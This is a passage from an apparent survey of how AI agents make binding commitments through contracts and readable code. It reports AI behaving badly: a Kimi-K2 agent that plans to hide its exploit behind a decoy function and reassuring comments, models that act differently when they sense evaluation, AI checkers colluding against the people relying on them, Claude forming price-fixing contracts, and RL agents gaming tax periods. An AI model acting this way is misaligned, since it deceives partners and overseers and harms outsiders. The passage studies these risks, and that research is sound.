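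The researchers then had agents based on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play two games against each other. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The other was a version of the Coin Game, in which a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Each agent wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, which could read the opponent's current code during play. The agent then saw the opponent's code and the results and wrote a new program, for ten rounds of writing in all. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

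All the agents were told to maximise their score. Some got no further guidance, some were also told to be as cooperative as possible and avoid deception, and some were allowed to mislead their opponents, including through the way they wrote their code. GPT-4o judged how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9% as independent, so the agents nearly always reacted to the code they had read.

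| Instructions | What the agents' programs mostly did |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Defended against the opponent's strategy and sometimes copied parts of it; rarely tried to exploit or mislead |
| No further guidance | Mixed defence with attempts to exploit weaknesses |
| Deception allowed | Tried to exploit weaknesses most often; the only group to write misleading programs with any regularity |

The deceptive agents had permission to deceive, so their behaviour doesn't show that models would deceive unprompted. The agents with no further guidance are more informative, since they looked for weaknesses to exploit when told only to raise and defend their score.

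Exploitation brought only moderate gains. The cooperative agents scored somewhat lower against the other two types than against each other, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the Coin Game, the agents with no further guidance took over the whole population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could come to dominate, depending on the starting mix.

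The programs themselves made little use of the opponent's code. They examined it most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often settling on variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat reacts to past moves, so it can sustain cooperation in a ten-round game without reading any code. The experiment shows that language models can study an opponent's code and adapt to it, but it's weaker evidence that they would use code as a commitment. A single-round game would test this better, because the programs would have no past moves to react to.

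In a smaller experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, even if it isn't identical. Two separately written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had just cooperated. This suggests a way to keep an extra space in the code from preventing cooperation. But the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may again have cooperated partly in response to past moves. It even suggested that a program might cooperate with very short code, on the assumption that such code is simple, though a program that always defects takes only two lines.

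Later work relies less on exact code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, also uses language models to interpret other agents' programs, but improves the programs through repeated written feedback. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), agents write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model carries them out. The paper describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other, where analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Prose is easier to write and understand, but two readers may interpret it differently, as with the natural-language contracts in the previous section.

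### What an exploiter gains from reading code

A program whose code is visible can't change its behaviour to surprise an attacker, and the attacker can run it repeatedly to look for a weakness. One of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents did roughly this in the Coin Game. It read its opponent's code and worked out that the opponent always headed for a coin by a fixed rule, never used randomness and ignored the other player's strategy. It then wrote a program to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and planned to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and reassuring comments.

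The published program lacks the planned decoy and comments, and anyone reading it can see that it simulates the opponent. It also seems to mix up the coins' colours when it makes its prediction, so the simulated opponent prefers the wrong coin. At least for this model in 2025, finding a weakness did not guarantee exploiting it successfully.

How much a reader can gain depends on the program. The simulating program is safe at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ a reader would see that always defecting earns 2.2 points, more than the 2 from cooperating. DUPOC loses nothing by being readable in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to it is to cooperate. Secrecy would hurt it, since other programs couldn't verify that it would cooperate.

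Some programs read code to find partners they can exploit. PrudentBot, another design from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 points. This might be good for everyone else in the long run, because Critch and colleagues suggest that such programs could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would leave constant defectors with fewer victims.

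Without that pressure, programs that are easy to exploit can survive. Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection among eight programs that could fully read each other's code, and every population that started with random proportions of these programs ended in full cooperation. Most of these populations still contained programs that always cooperate, alongside DUPOC. By then no program was exploiting them. A new type of program could have, but the simulation didn't allow new types to appear.

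Showing code is riskier in bargaining than in the prisoner's dilemma. If a buyer's agent has a rule to pay up to $500, a seller who reads the rule will probably ask for $500. Negotiations in Wyse and colleagues' board game also became more lopsided when players could see each other's situation. An agent could instead show only the code that governs delivery or payment and keep its price limit secret, provided the hidden code can't override the visible code.

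Readable code can also help agents cooperate against somebody else. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work. If each system can tell that the others will cover for it, they may collude against the people relying on those checks.

### Is the program on display the one that runs?

In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer reads the players' programs and runs those same files, so nobody can show one program and use another. Two companies' agents on separate servers have no such guarantee. One agent could send the other a copy of DUPOC and then run a program that always defects.

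Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action they want. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. So however sophisticated the programs are, showing each other their code doesn't help agents commit if the code can change without the reader noticing.

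A blockchain can guarantee that a smart contract's published code is the code that runs, because the blockchain's operators run it themselves. Cryptographic methods can also be used to prove which model is running. But even a a verified program commits its owner only to the actions the program controls. If the owner empties the account before the program pays, the other side won't get its money, even though the code it read was the code that ran.

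### Inspecting a neural network

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls program games a natural model of dealings between AI agents, because software can be more transparent to other software than people are to each other. This argument is more convincing for ordinary programs than for neural networks such as language models. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell whether it will cooperate just by reading them.

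The copy-matching method applies most directly to AI agents, since a computer can check that two files of weights are identical. But two agents can run the same model with different instructions, and one may be told to cooperate while the other is told to cheat. The comparison would therefore also have to cover the instructions, the tools and anything else that affects the agents' choices, and owners would often want to keep some of this private.

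Proof-based cooperation is much harder. DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated, and it usually couldn't analyse a large network. Critch and colleagues describe a less demanding version, in which each program proves only that the other cooperates with at least a given probability. If that probability is 95%, both cooperate at least 90% of the time. But someone would still have to prove the 95%, and running a network many times gives only an estimate. Researchers have begun trying to read strategies directly from a network's weights, as in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026).

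An agent can simulate another without understanding the other's weights, since it only has to run them. But this works only if the network being simulated can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. A network that can could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, earning 3 points every time against Oesterheld's program. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, and connect it to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

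A weaker option is to give agents partial information about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), some agents see only a percentage showing how similarly they and the other agent make decisions, based on both agents' answers to test questions. Duclaux and colleagues found in their simulations that more information generally led to more cooperation, even when it didn't identify the other program exactly. But a version of DUPOC that acts on partial information is no longer protected against exploitation. An agent could answer the test questions just as its partner would and still defect in the game.

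Agents can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a short program and letting it decide, as Kimi-K2 did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. The other side then only needs to understand the program and check that the program, not the network that wrote it, controls the decision.

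## Can valid commitments be used to take gains from others?

An enforced contract or a readable program can assure an agent that its partner will do what it promised, but not that the deal is a good one. One agent can take most of the benefit of an agreement even when everyone accepted it and kept to it. In some games, a binding commitment by one player leaves the others worse off than if nobody could commit.

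### How much can a proposer keep?

A proposer can get at most the highest total reward minus what the others would get without a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, the highest total is −2 and B gets −2 without a deal, so A can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0. A reaches this limit by adding a signing fee of 1 to the 1.5 contract, which leaves B with −2, the same as without a contract.

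With more players, the proposer can gain much more. In the *n*-player prisoner's dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues use, each player gets *n* points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. With eight players, the best total is 64. The other seven will each sign for 1 point, so the proposer can keep 57 instead of the 8 that an equal split would give.

Who proposes the contract also matters a lot. In one of their experiments, cars and an ambulance approach a point where lanes merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, and a car loses only 1. Suppose one car can save the ambulance one step by waiting one step. If the ambulance proposes the contract, it can pay the car 1 point and keep a gain of 99. If the car proposes, it can charge the ambulance 100 for letting it through. Both contracts are valid and lead to the same driving, but most people would call only the car's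 contract extortionate. Limits on payments would reduce what the car could charge, though Christoffersen and colleagues warn that such limits may also lower the total reward.

In practice a proposer may get much less than the maximum. B's payoff "without a deal" includes what it could get by dealing with another agent, so if another agent offers B a contract worth −1.2, A can charge a fee of at most 0.2. B might also commit beforehand to refuse anything below −1, and if A knows this, A's best offer is an even split. An agent that learns by trial and error may stop signing if it gains nothing, which is apparently why Ivanov and colleagues' mediator left the disadvantaged player slightly better off than it would have been alone.

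Even a greedy proposer can't push B below its no-deal score, because B can refuse. B loses this protection when agents can commit without anybody's consent.

### Promises that nobody can refuse

Suppose each agent can announce binding promises of the form "I will pay you this much if we end up with that outcome". In the prisoner's dilemma, such promises can secure cooperation in the same way as the contracts described earlier. But *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) showed that they do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even if the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write.

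*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| A goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The players' total score is highest, at 3, when A swerves and B goes straight. This is already an equilibrium, so they don't need a contract to reach it. But A would rather have 2 points than 1, so it promises to pay B 20 points if A swerves and B goes straight. This lowers A's score for that outcome from 1 to −19. A now does better by going straight whatever B does, so the promise works as a threat. B swerves, because 0 is better than −10. A gets 2 points, B gets 0 instead of 2, and A never pays, because the outcome it promised to pay for doesn't happen. Any promise above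 11 points would have the same effect.

B can use the same trick by promising to pay A 20 points if B swerves and A goes straight. If both make their promises at the same time, each does better by going straight whatever the other does, so both go straight and get −10.

A player who correctly predicts the other's promise can avoid this crash. It can cancel that promise by promising the same amount back for the same outcome, then add a threatening promise of its own. Either player can secure 2 points this way, but the highest total is 3, so they can't both have 2. Whatever definite promises they make, at least one player would want to change its own, so no such pair is an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by using its power to commit and both may lose when both use it.

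Promised payments can also harm the player who receives them. In another of their examples, A and B each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 0, and if they choose differently, each loses 2 points. If both choose Y, A gets 10 and B loses 3. Without payments, they both choose X. Both choosing Y would yield a total of 7, so A could pay B enough for both to gain. But a promise of only 1 point makes Y as good as X for B when A chooses Y. If they then settle on Y, A ends with 9 points and B with −2. B would have had 0 without the promise, so it would have vetoed the promise if it could.

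One remedy is to let any player cancel all the promises before play starts. A would then have to offer B a real gain, for example by promising 6 points, which leaves A with 4 and B with 3. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since it lets players void each other's binding contracts. They propose a gradual procedure instead:

1. Each player publicly promises payments, up to a small limit.
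2. The players vote on whether to have another round of promises, and continue only if everyone agrees.
3. When somebody votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

With a limit of 1 point per round, A can promise 1 more point in each of six rounds. If both players choose Y, these promises lower A's score from 10 to 4 and raise the other player's from −3 to 3. If either player departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both choose X. A last-minute promise of 1 point can't undo this fallback, because a player who abandons X alone loses 2 points.

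Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the procedure can reach any division of the highest total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. The proof again shows what *can* be an equilibrium. A division of 6 points for A and 1 for B qualifies, so the procedure can support a very uneven split as well as a fair one. The researchers acknowledge that agents might not find an efficient outcome on their own, and suggest agreeing on a default split. They also note that bad outcomes can't differ much from the original ones, since any player can stop after the first small round.

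The timing of offers may help too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players achieve more of a certain type of efficiency when they take turns making binding offers than when they make them simultaneously.

### Competing to set the terms

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gets 0 as the proposer and −2 as the responder. The right to propose is worth the difference of 2 points, which is the whole surplus, so agents have good reason to compete for it. Suppose the agent that spends more, perhaps on faster computers or on fees to get its message in first, always wins this right, and neither agent gets its money back. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 2 points, with an average of 1. Together they spend the whole surplus on average, so they end up no better off than without a contract.

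Changing the proposer during play causes a different problem. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that an agent may steer the game towards a position where it would do well if talks failed, because the next proposer then has to offer it more. This is how the agents in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, described earlier, got stuck with a poor total. The paper's theorem still holds when the same agent makes every proposal, so repeated proposals alone don't cause the problem.

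Agents can also compete by committing to a demand. Suppose two agents have 10 points to share. If neither commits, they take 5 each. If only one commits to accepting no less than 7, the other will settle for the remaining 3. If both make that commitment, there is no deal and they get nothing.

| | B waits | B commits to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| A commits to 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

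This is also a game of chicken. If A commits first and B sees it, A gets 7 points, so each agent wants to commit before the other does, possibly before it has thought carefully about the consequences. If they decide without seeing each other's choice, and A expects B to commit with probability $p$, A does better by committing when

$$7(1-p) > 5(1-p) + 3p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 0.4.$$

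In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 40% of the time. Both commit and lose everything 16% of the time. Each averages 4.2 points, compared with the 5 they would get if neither could commit.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes such contests more generally. Each agent eventually commits to a program that will bargain on its behalf. Before that, it can commit to some limits on what the program may do, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer and developing better ways to commit. Once each agent knows the other's program, the programs exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. Otherwise, each agent takes its outside option, which might be to walk away or start a conflict.

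In this model, the first agent to commit doesn't automatically win, because commitments can be conditional. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A rival that had already committed to demanding 70% would end up in conflict with it. The same program takes everything from agents that always back down, much as PrudentBot exploits programs that always cooperate.

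An agent can also protect itself by refusing to learn what the other agent has committed to. In the 10-point game, B gains from demanding 7 only if A finds out and backs down. If A has blocked that information and will insist on 5, B gets 5 by waiting and nothing by committing to 7. But B may commit anyway unless it knows that A won't find out. DiGiovanni calls the tactic risky because B might be trying it too.

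Reputation is another reason to doubt that the fastest agent would always win. An agent that expects many more negotiations might accept a damaging conflict now so that others don't learn that it gives in. DiGiovanni's model leaves this out because it considers only two agents at a time. It also assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. But it doesn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium, so two agents that misjudge each other may lock in incompatible demands. This seems realistic for agents that meet once and have nothing to learn from. The model is conceptual and comes without experiments, so it is still a conjecture that trained agents would race to commit.

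### Threats and side contracts

The games so far all gave the players something to share. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which A takes something from B. B has a coin and can keep it or hand it to A. A can then decide whether to detonate a nuclear weapon. Without commitments, B keeps the coin because A's threat to detonate would be empty. But if A first deploys a smart contract that detonates the weapon unless A receives the coin, B hands it over. Earlier we could rule out empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but a device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding, so they are no longer empty.

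Payments for good behaviour have a similar weakness. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), agents pay each other not to deviate from an agreed plan. Suppose that if B deviated, B would gain 1 point and A would lose 10. Any payment from A between 1 and 10 points would prevent this. Because A may not know how much B would gain, the paper limits the payment only by A's worst possible loss. These payments are meant to support cooperation, but the limit suggests that an agent could earn more by becoming more dangerous to others.

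Landis and Schwartzbach use "side contract" for a smart contract that a player deploys to act for it in another game. A game is "side contract resilient" if letting players deploy side contracts doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs, no matter who deploys first. They tested two escrow contracts that earlier researchers had proved safe when players have no side contracts.

One of these contracts handles sales of digital files. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, so the contract can check later whether the seller sent the right file. Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each side pays a deposit of 20. If the buyer accepts the file, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer rejects it, the contract checks the fingerprint. The buyer gets all its money back if the file was wrong, but loses both the price and its deposit if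 the file was correct. The equilibrium is an honest sale, in which the buyer gains 40.

The seller can then deploy a side contract that sends a wrong file unless the buyer has bound itself to reject the correct one. The buyer needs its own side contract to do this, because otherwise it would accept the correct file once it arrived. If the buyer binds itself, it receives the file but loses its deposit, for a gain of 100 − 60 − 20 = 20. If it doesn't, it gets a wrong file and a refund, for a gain of 0. So the buyer binds itself, and loses 20 under a contract that was safe without side contracts.

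However, the seller doesn't receive the lost deposit and makes no more than in an honest sale. The attack works in theory because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an agent with nothing to gain or lose prefers to harm the other agent. A purely selfish seller would have no reason to attack, unless it could also use its side contract to demand money from the buyer.

The other escrow contract sends disputes to an outside arbiter that is right more often than not. This makes it risky for the seller to force the buyer into a false dispute, because the arbiter might mistakenly side with the buyer. The seller's threat is also too weak to make the buyer give in. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is resilient, even though it serves nearly the same purpose as the vulnerable one.

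A computer can efficiently check resilience in two-player games where the players can see each other's moves. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), by the same researchers, shows that the problem is intractable in general. Developers may still be able to prove that a particular contract is safe, but they can't rely on a quick test that works for every contract.

### Collusion against outsiders

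An agreement needs the consent of the agents that sign it, but not of others who may have to pay for it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, show how one bidder's smart contract can turn an auction into a conspiracy against the seller. (Stackelberg was an economist who modelled markets in which one firm commits before the others.)

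Suppose three bidders compete for two identical items, which are worth 30, 50 and 80 to them, and everyone knows these values. Winners pay what they bid. Normally, bidders 2 and 3 each bid slightly more than 30, just enough to beat bidder 1. Bidder 3 now deploys a contract that bids two cents if the others bind themselves to bid one cent, and slightly more than 30 if they don't. If they agree, bidder 3 is sure to get an item, and the auction chooses between the other two at random. Bidder 2 agrees because it can expect to gain about 25, half of 50, compared with about 20 in the normal auction. Bidder 1 agrees because it would win nothing in the normal auction.

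Bidder 1 could launch the attack instead by threatening to bid slightly more than 50. It would lose about 20 by carrying out the threat, but the smart contract makes the threat credible. The following table ignores the cents.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal auction | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 130 |
| Bidder 3's contract, all agree | 15 | 25 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
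| Bidder 1's contract, all agree | 30 | 25 | 40 | 0 | 95 |
| Bidder 1 carries out its threat | −20 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 110 |

The seller loses all its income in both versions of the attack. The total gain also falls, because the items no longer always go to the bidders that value them most. The attack can even leave a buyer worse off, although Landis and Schwartzbach describe it as benefiting all the buyers. In their three-bidder example, bidder 3 agrees to bidder 1's contract because it gets 40 by agreeing rather than 30, but it would have had 50 in the normal auction.

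The attack also works in larger auctions if the bidders' values aren't too far apart. Let there be $n$ bidders for $m$ items, and let the attacker guarantee items to a group of $k$ bidders that includes itself. Everyone else enters a lottery with a chance of $(m-k)/(n-k)$ of winning. If $c$ is the normal price, a bidder with value $v$ prefers the lottery when

$$\frac{m-k}{n-k}\,v > v - c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{v}{c} < \frac{n-k}{n-m}.$$

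If there are 130 bidders and 100 items, and only the attacker is guaranteed an item, this holds for every bidder who values an item at less than 4.3 times the normal price. The attacker can win over bidders with higher values by guaranteeing them items too. Landis and Schwartzbach show that when values are spread evenly over a range and there are many items, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by up to 53%.

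The items could be places in a blockchain's next block, which users bid for by offering tips to the operators. On Ethereum, users also pay a base fee that the attack wouldn't remove, so the operators would lose only the tips.

Actual bidders would be harder to organise, because they don't know each other's values exactly and those who dislike risk may prefer the normal auction to a lottery. Bidders can also block the attack if enough of them commit to ignoring such contracts before the attacker commits, but this leads to another race. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) likewise assumes that the attacker commits first, and leaves open what would happen if every participant could commit. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) applies the method to a market with several vendors and one buyer, and shows that contracts create an equilibrium there that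 doesn't exist without them. These are all mathematical results about idealised players, not records of actual attacks.

Agents can collude without threats or clever side contracts. Under the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, rich enough contracts maximise the total reward of the agents in the game, without counting the effects on customers or competitors outside it. If the prisoner's dilemma is a price war between two shops, "cooperating" means keeping prices high, so a contract that makes the shops cooperate creates a cartel.

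### What agents have done with the opportunity

In Gifting, the chip game of Hughes and colleagues, trained agents learned to form alliances by signing contracts, and an alliance could gain only at the third player's expense. The designers built the game around such alliances and supplied the contracts, so the result doesn't show that agents would seek out victims when everyone could gain.

Language models have also used contracts in a way that would hurt customers in a real market. In Tewolde and colleagues' traveler's dilemma, two sellers both gain if neither undercuts the other, and Claude earned most of that gain when it could use contracts. The game had no customers and the prompts never mentioned any, so the models may have treated it as only a puzzle about numbers. An agent that sets real prices could sign the same sort of contract for the same reason.

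There is less evidence about agents exploiting the partners who sign with them. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, language models often agreed to contracts that gave points to only one side, though the weaker player could still gain from the help it received. We can't tell from Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments whether a trained proposer would take the whole surplus, because their agents had no signing fee to set and the results give only the group's total reward, not how the agents divided it. Adding a fee to those games and recording each agent's reward would test this directly.

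## Do agents break agreements or meet only their letter?

An agent that has signed a fair contract can still take advantage of its partner by breaking the contract, or by keeping to the wording without doing what its partner wanted.

Some language models broke most of their promises in Wyse and colleagues' board game, but they hadn't been trained to play it, so we can't tell from this when breaking an agreement benefits an agent in the long run. Experiments with the game Diplomacy are better evidence on that question.

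### Breaking deals in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They all move at the same time, and a unit often needs another player's support to win a fight, so players negotiate before each turn. Under the normal rules, nobody has to keep a promise. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that had learned to play well without talking, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers froze what the agents had learned and added hand-written procedures for negotiating.

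They tested two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only deal two players can make is to keep the peace for the next turn, and it takes effect if both propose it. Under Propose-Choose, a player can offer each of the others a deal that specifies exactly what both will do next turn. Each player then picks one deal from those it has offered or received, and a deal takes effect only if both partners pick it.

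The agents judge a deal by simulating what might happen next turn with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, they look for the deal that maximises

$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0),$$

where $d_i$ is player $i$'s chance of winning with the deal and $d_i^0$ its chance without it. For example, a deal that raises the two chances by 2 and 3 percentage points scores 6, and beats one that raises them by 5 and 1 points, which scores 5. The designers therefore ruled out most of the lopsided contracts that a greedy proposer would choose.

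In Diplomacy games where deals were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. A player can gain in Diplomacy only if others lose, so these extra wins meant fewer wins for the agents that couldn't negotiate.

The researchers then made the deals non-binding and introduced agents that break them. The types differ in what they do after making a deal.

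| Agent | What it does after making a deal | Origin of this behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it | Programmed |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores it | Programmed |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks it whenever simulations show a gain, assuming that the partner keeps it | Programmed |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but makes no more deals with a partner that has broken one | Programmed |
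| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but works against a partner that has broken one | Programmed |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps it until a good moment to break it, then acts like a Conditional Deviator | Programmed, except for two numbers that determine the moment |

Even Simple Deviators did significantly better than the Baseline Negotiators they played against, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Sanctioning Agents removed this advantage when they were in the majority. After a partner breaks a deal, a Sanctioning Agent switches from maximising its own chance of winning to maximising that chance minus the deviator's, so it will accept a drop of 1 percentage point in its own chance if that lowers the deviator's by 3. Binary Negotiators, which only stop dealing with the deviator, gave weaker protection.

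A Conditional Deviator does badly here partly because it breaks deals for tiny gains early in the game, when its victims have plenty of time to retaliate. The Learned Deviator waits to break a deal until the immediate gain is above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below another. The researchers tested a grid of threshold pairs, with over 40,000 games per pair against six Sanctioning Agents.

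With the best thresholds the researchers tried, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its deals under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. It won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often, respectively, than a Sanctioning Agent. If the seven players' chances add up to 100%, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each opponent. Even this advantage may be partly luck, because chance alone would typically move it by about 1.4 percentage points in 40,000 games, and reporting the best settings tends to favor lucky results.

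The few breaches came late. Under Mutual Proposal, the Learned Deviator first broke a deal around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of these games, but it might have won many of them anyway, because it waited until its partners were weak. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy this way too, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

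Optimisation therefore made this agent almost honest, but only because breaking a deal would usually hurt it later in the game. An AI agent that exists for a single deal leaves its partner little time to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would protect the partner much less. The experiment also doesn't show that an agent would discover betrayal by itself, because the researchers supplied the option and the search only chose when to use it.

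Another weakness of retaliation is that it hurts the agent that retaliates. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing, and some might start to break deals themselves.

### How much compensation is enough?

Partners can instead agree on compensation before they start. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies this in a model where a player can give up $c$ points to give its partner a larger number, $b$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, this is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections with 1 point subtracted from every score, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0.

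Before playing, a "proposer" offers to arrange an agreement at a cost of $\varepsilon$ to itself. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay it compensation $\delta$. If the partner declines, the two don't play and both get 0. Ordinary defectors decline. Two other types try to take advantage of the proposer:

- **Fake committers** accept the agreement and then defect.
- **Commitment free-riders** accept and cooperate, but never arrange an agreement themselves. Without one, they defect.

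The following scores are for $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\delta = 1.5$. When two proposers meet, only one has to arrange the agreement, so each loses 0.2 from its score on average.

| The proposer meets | Proposer's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A commitment free-rider | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A fake committer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A defector | 0 | 0 |

The proposer never scores more than its partner. Proposers can still spread through a population because they do well with each other, while two free-riders or two fake committers get nothing. Han and colleagues ask when proposers earn more than a rival type if the two are equally common. Against free-riders, this requires

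$$\left(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + (b - c - \varepsilon) > b - c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < \tfrac{2}{3}(b-c).$$

The left side is what a proposer gets from meeting one proposer and one free-rider, and the right side is what a free-rider gets from the same two meetings. Doing the same for fake committers gives

$$\left(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + (\delta - c - \varepsilon) > b - \delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta > c + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon.$$

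In the example, arranging the agreement must cost less than 0.67, and compensation must be more than 1.3. With compensation just over 1, a partner who has signed would already earn more by cooperating than by defecting. The extra 0.3 is needed because the proposer must also recover what it spent arranging the agreement.

Once compensation is high enough, raising it further makes little difference, since free-riders never pay it. The cost of arranging agreements then matters most. If that cost rises above the limit, free-riders replace the proposers, and the agreements that free-riders depend on disappear.

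If a proposer refuses to play unless its partner pays half of this cost, the limit on $\varepsilon$ rises from $\tfrac{2}{3}(b-c)$ to $2(b-c)$, or from 0.67 to 2 in the example. By the same calculation as before, compensation then has to exceed only $c + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon$.

The proposer may also have to pay before it knows whether the other side will accept, for instance by hiring a lawyer. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* analyses this case separately. The proposer then loses $\varepsilon$ each time an ordinary defector declines. If two proposers still split the cost, proposers can compete with defectors only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\tfrac{2}{3}(b-c)$, the same limit as for free-riders.

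The minimum compensation of 1.3 in the example assumes that a fake committer always pays. If the proposer collects only with probability $p$, it gets $p\delta$ on average, so compensation has to be $1/p$ times as high. With a court that collects half the time, the minimum would rise to 2.6. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, an overview of this line of research, warns that penalties should not be too high either. One reason for caution is that an agent can pay a penalty by mistake, as probably happened with the extreme contracts that some language models signed.

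No agent in these models invents a strategy, because the researchers wrote the fake committers and free-riders into them.

### Learning to time income

Compensation can stop an agent from breaking an agreement, but not from finding an easier way to keep it. Some of the best evidence that trained agents do this comes from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), which simulates a tax system. Its reinforcement learning agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each agent is trained to earn as much money as possible for as little work as possible. The simulation runs for ten tax periods, and the government divides the tax revenue equally among the agents.

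The most skilled agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their total tax. This works if the tax rate falls as income rises. The invented rates below show the effect on an agent that earns 400 coins over two periods.

| Tax rates | Tax if it earns 200 in each period | Tax if it earns 400, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100 coins, 10% on the rest | 120 | 80 |
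| 10% on the first 100 coins, 50% on the rest | 120 | 160 |

The agents alternated between high and low incomes under two tax systems with low rates on some high incomes. In a later version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal system, in which rates rise with income. This difference is more convincing evidence of tax avoidance than uneven income alone, which could also arise if an agent collected materials in one period and built in the next for other reasons.

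The agents learned to pay less tax through trial and error, without being told to look for ways to do it. An agent might learn to exploit a badly written contract in the same way. But in the 2020 experiments, the researchers first let the agents learn to work without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate. This preparation resembles the forced practice that helped other agents learn to use contracts.

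The agents also stayed within the rules. In the journal version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) distinguish timing income from tax evasion, which was impossible because the government could see everything the agents earned. But the government taxed each period separately, and the agents took advantage of this by timing their income.

It is less clear how much harm the agents did. In one of the two tax systems they gamed, an AI planner set the rates, learning at the same time as the agents. Despite the tax avoidance, its rates scored 16% higher than the next best system in the 2020 experiments, measured by equality multiplied by productivity. A designer may therefore do better to tolerate some gaming than to choose rules that prevent it but discourage work. The agents had also never agreed to the tax system, so they weren't cheating a partner who had negotiated in good faith.

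### Giving your own agent false information

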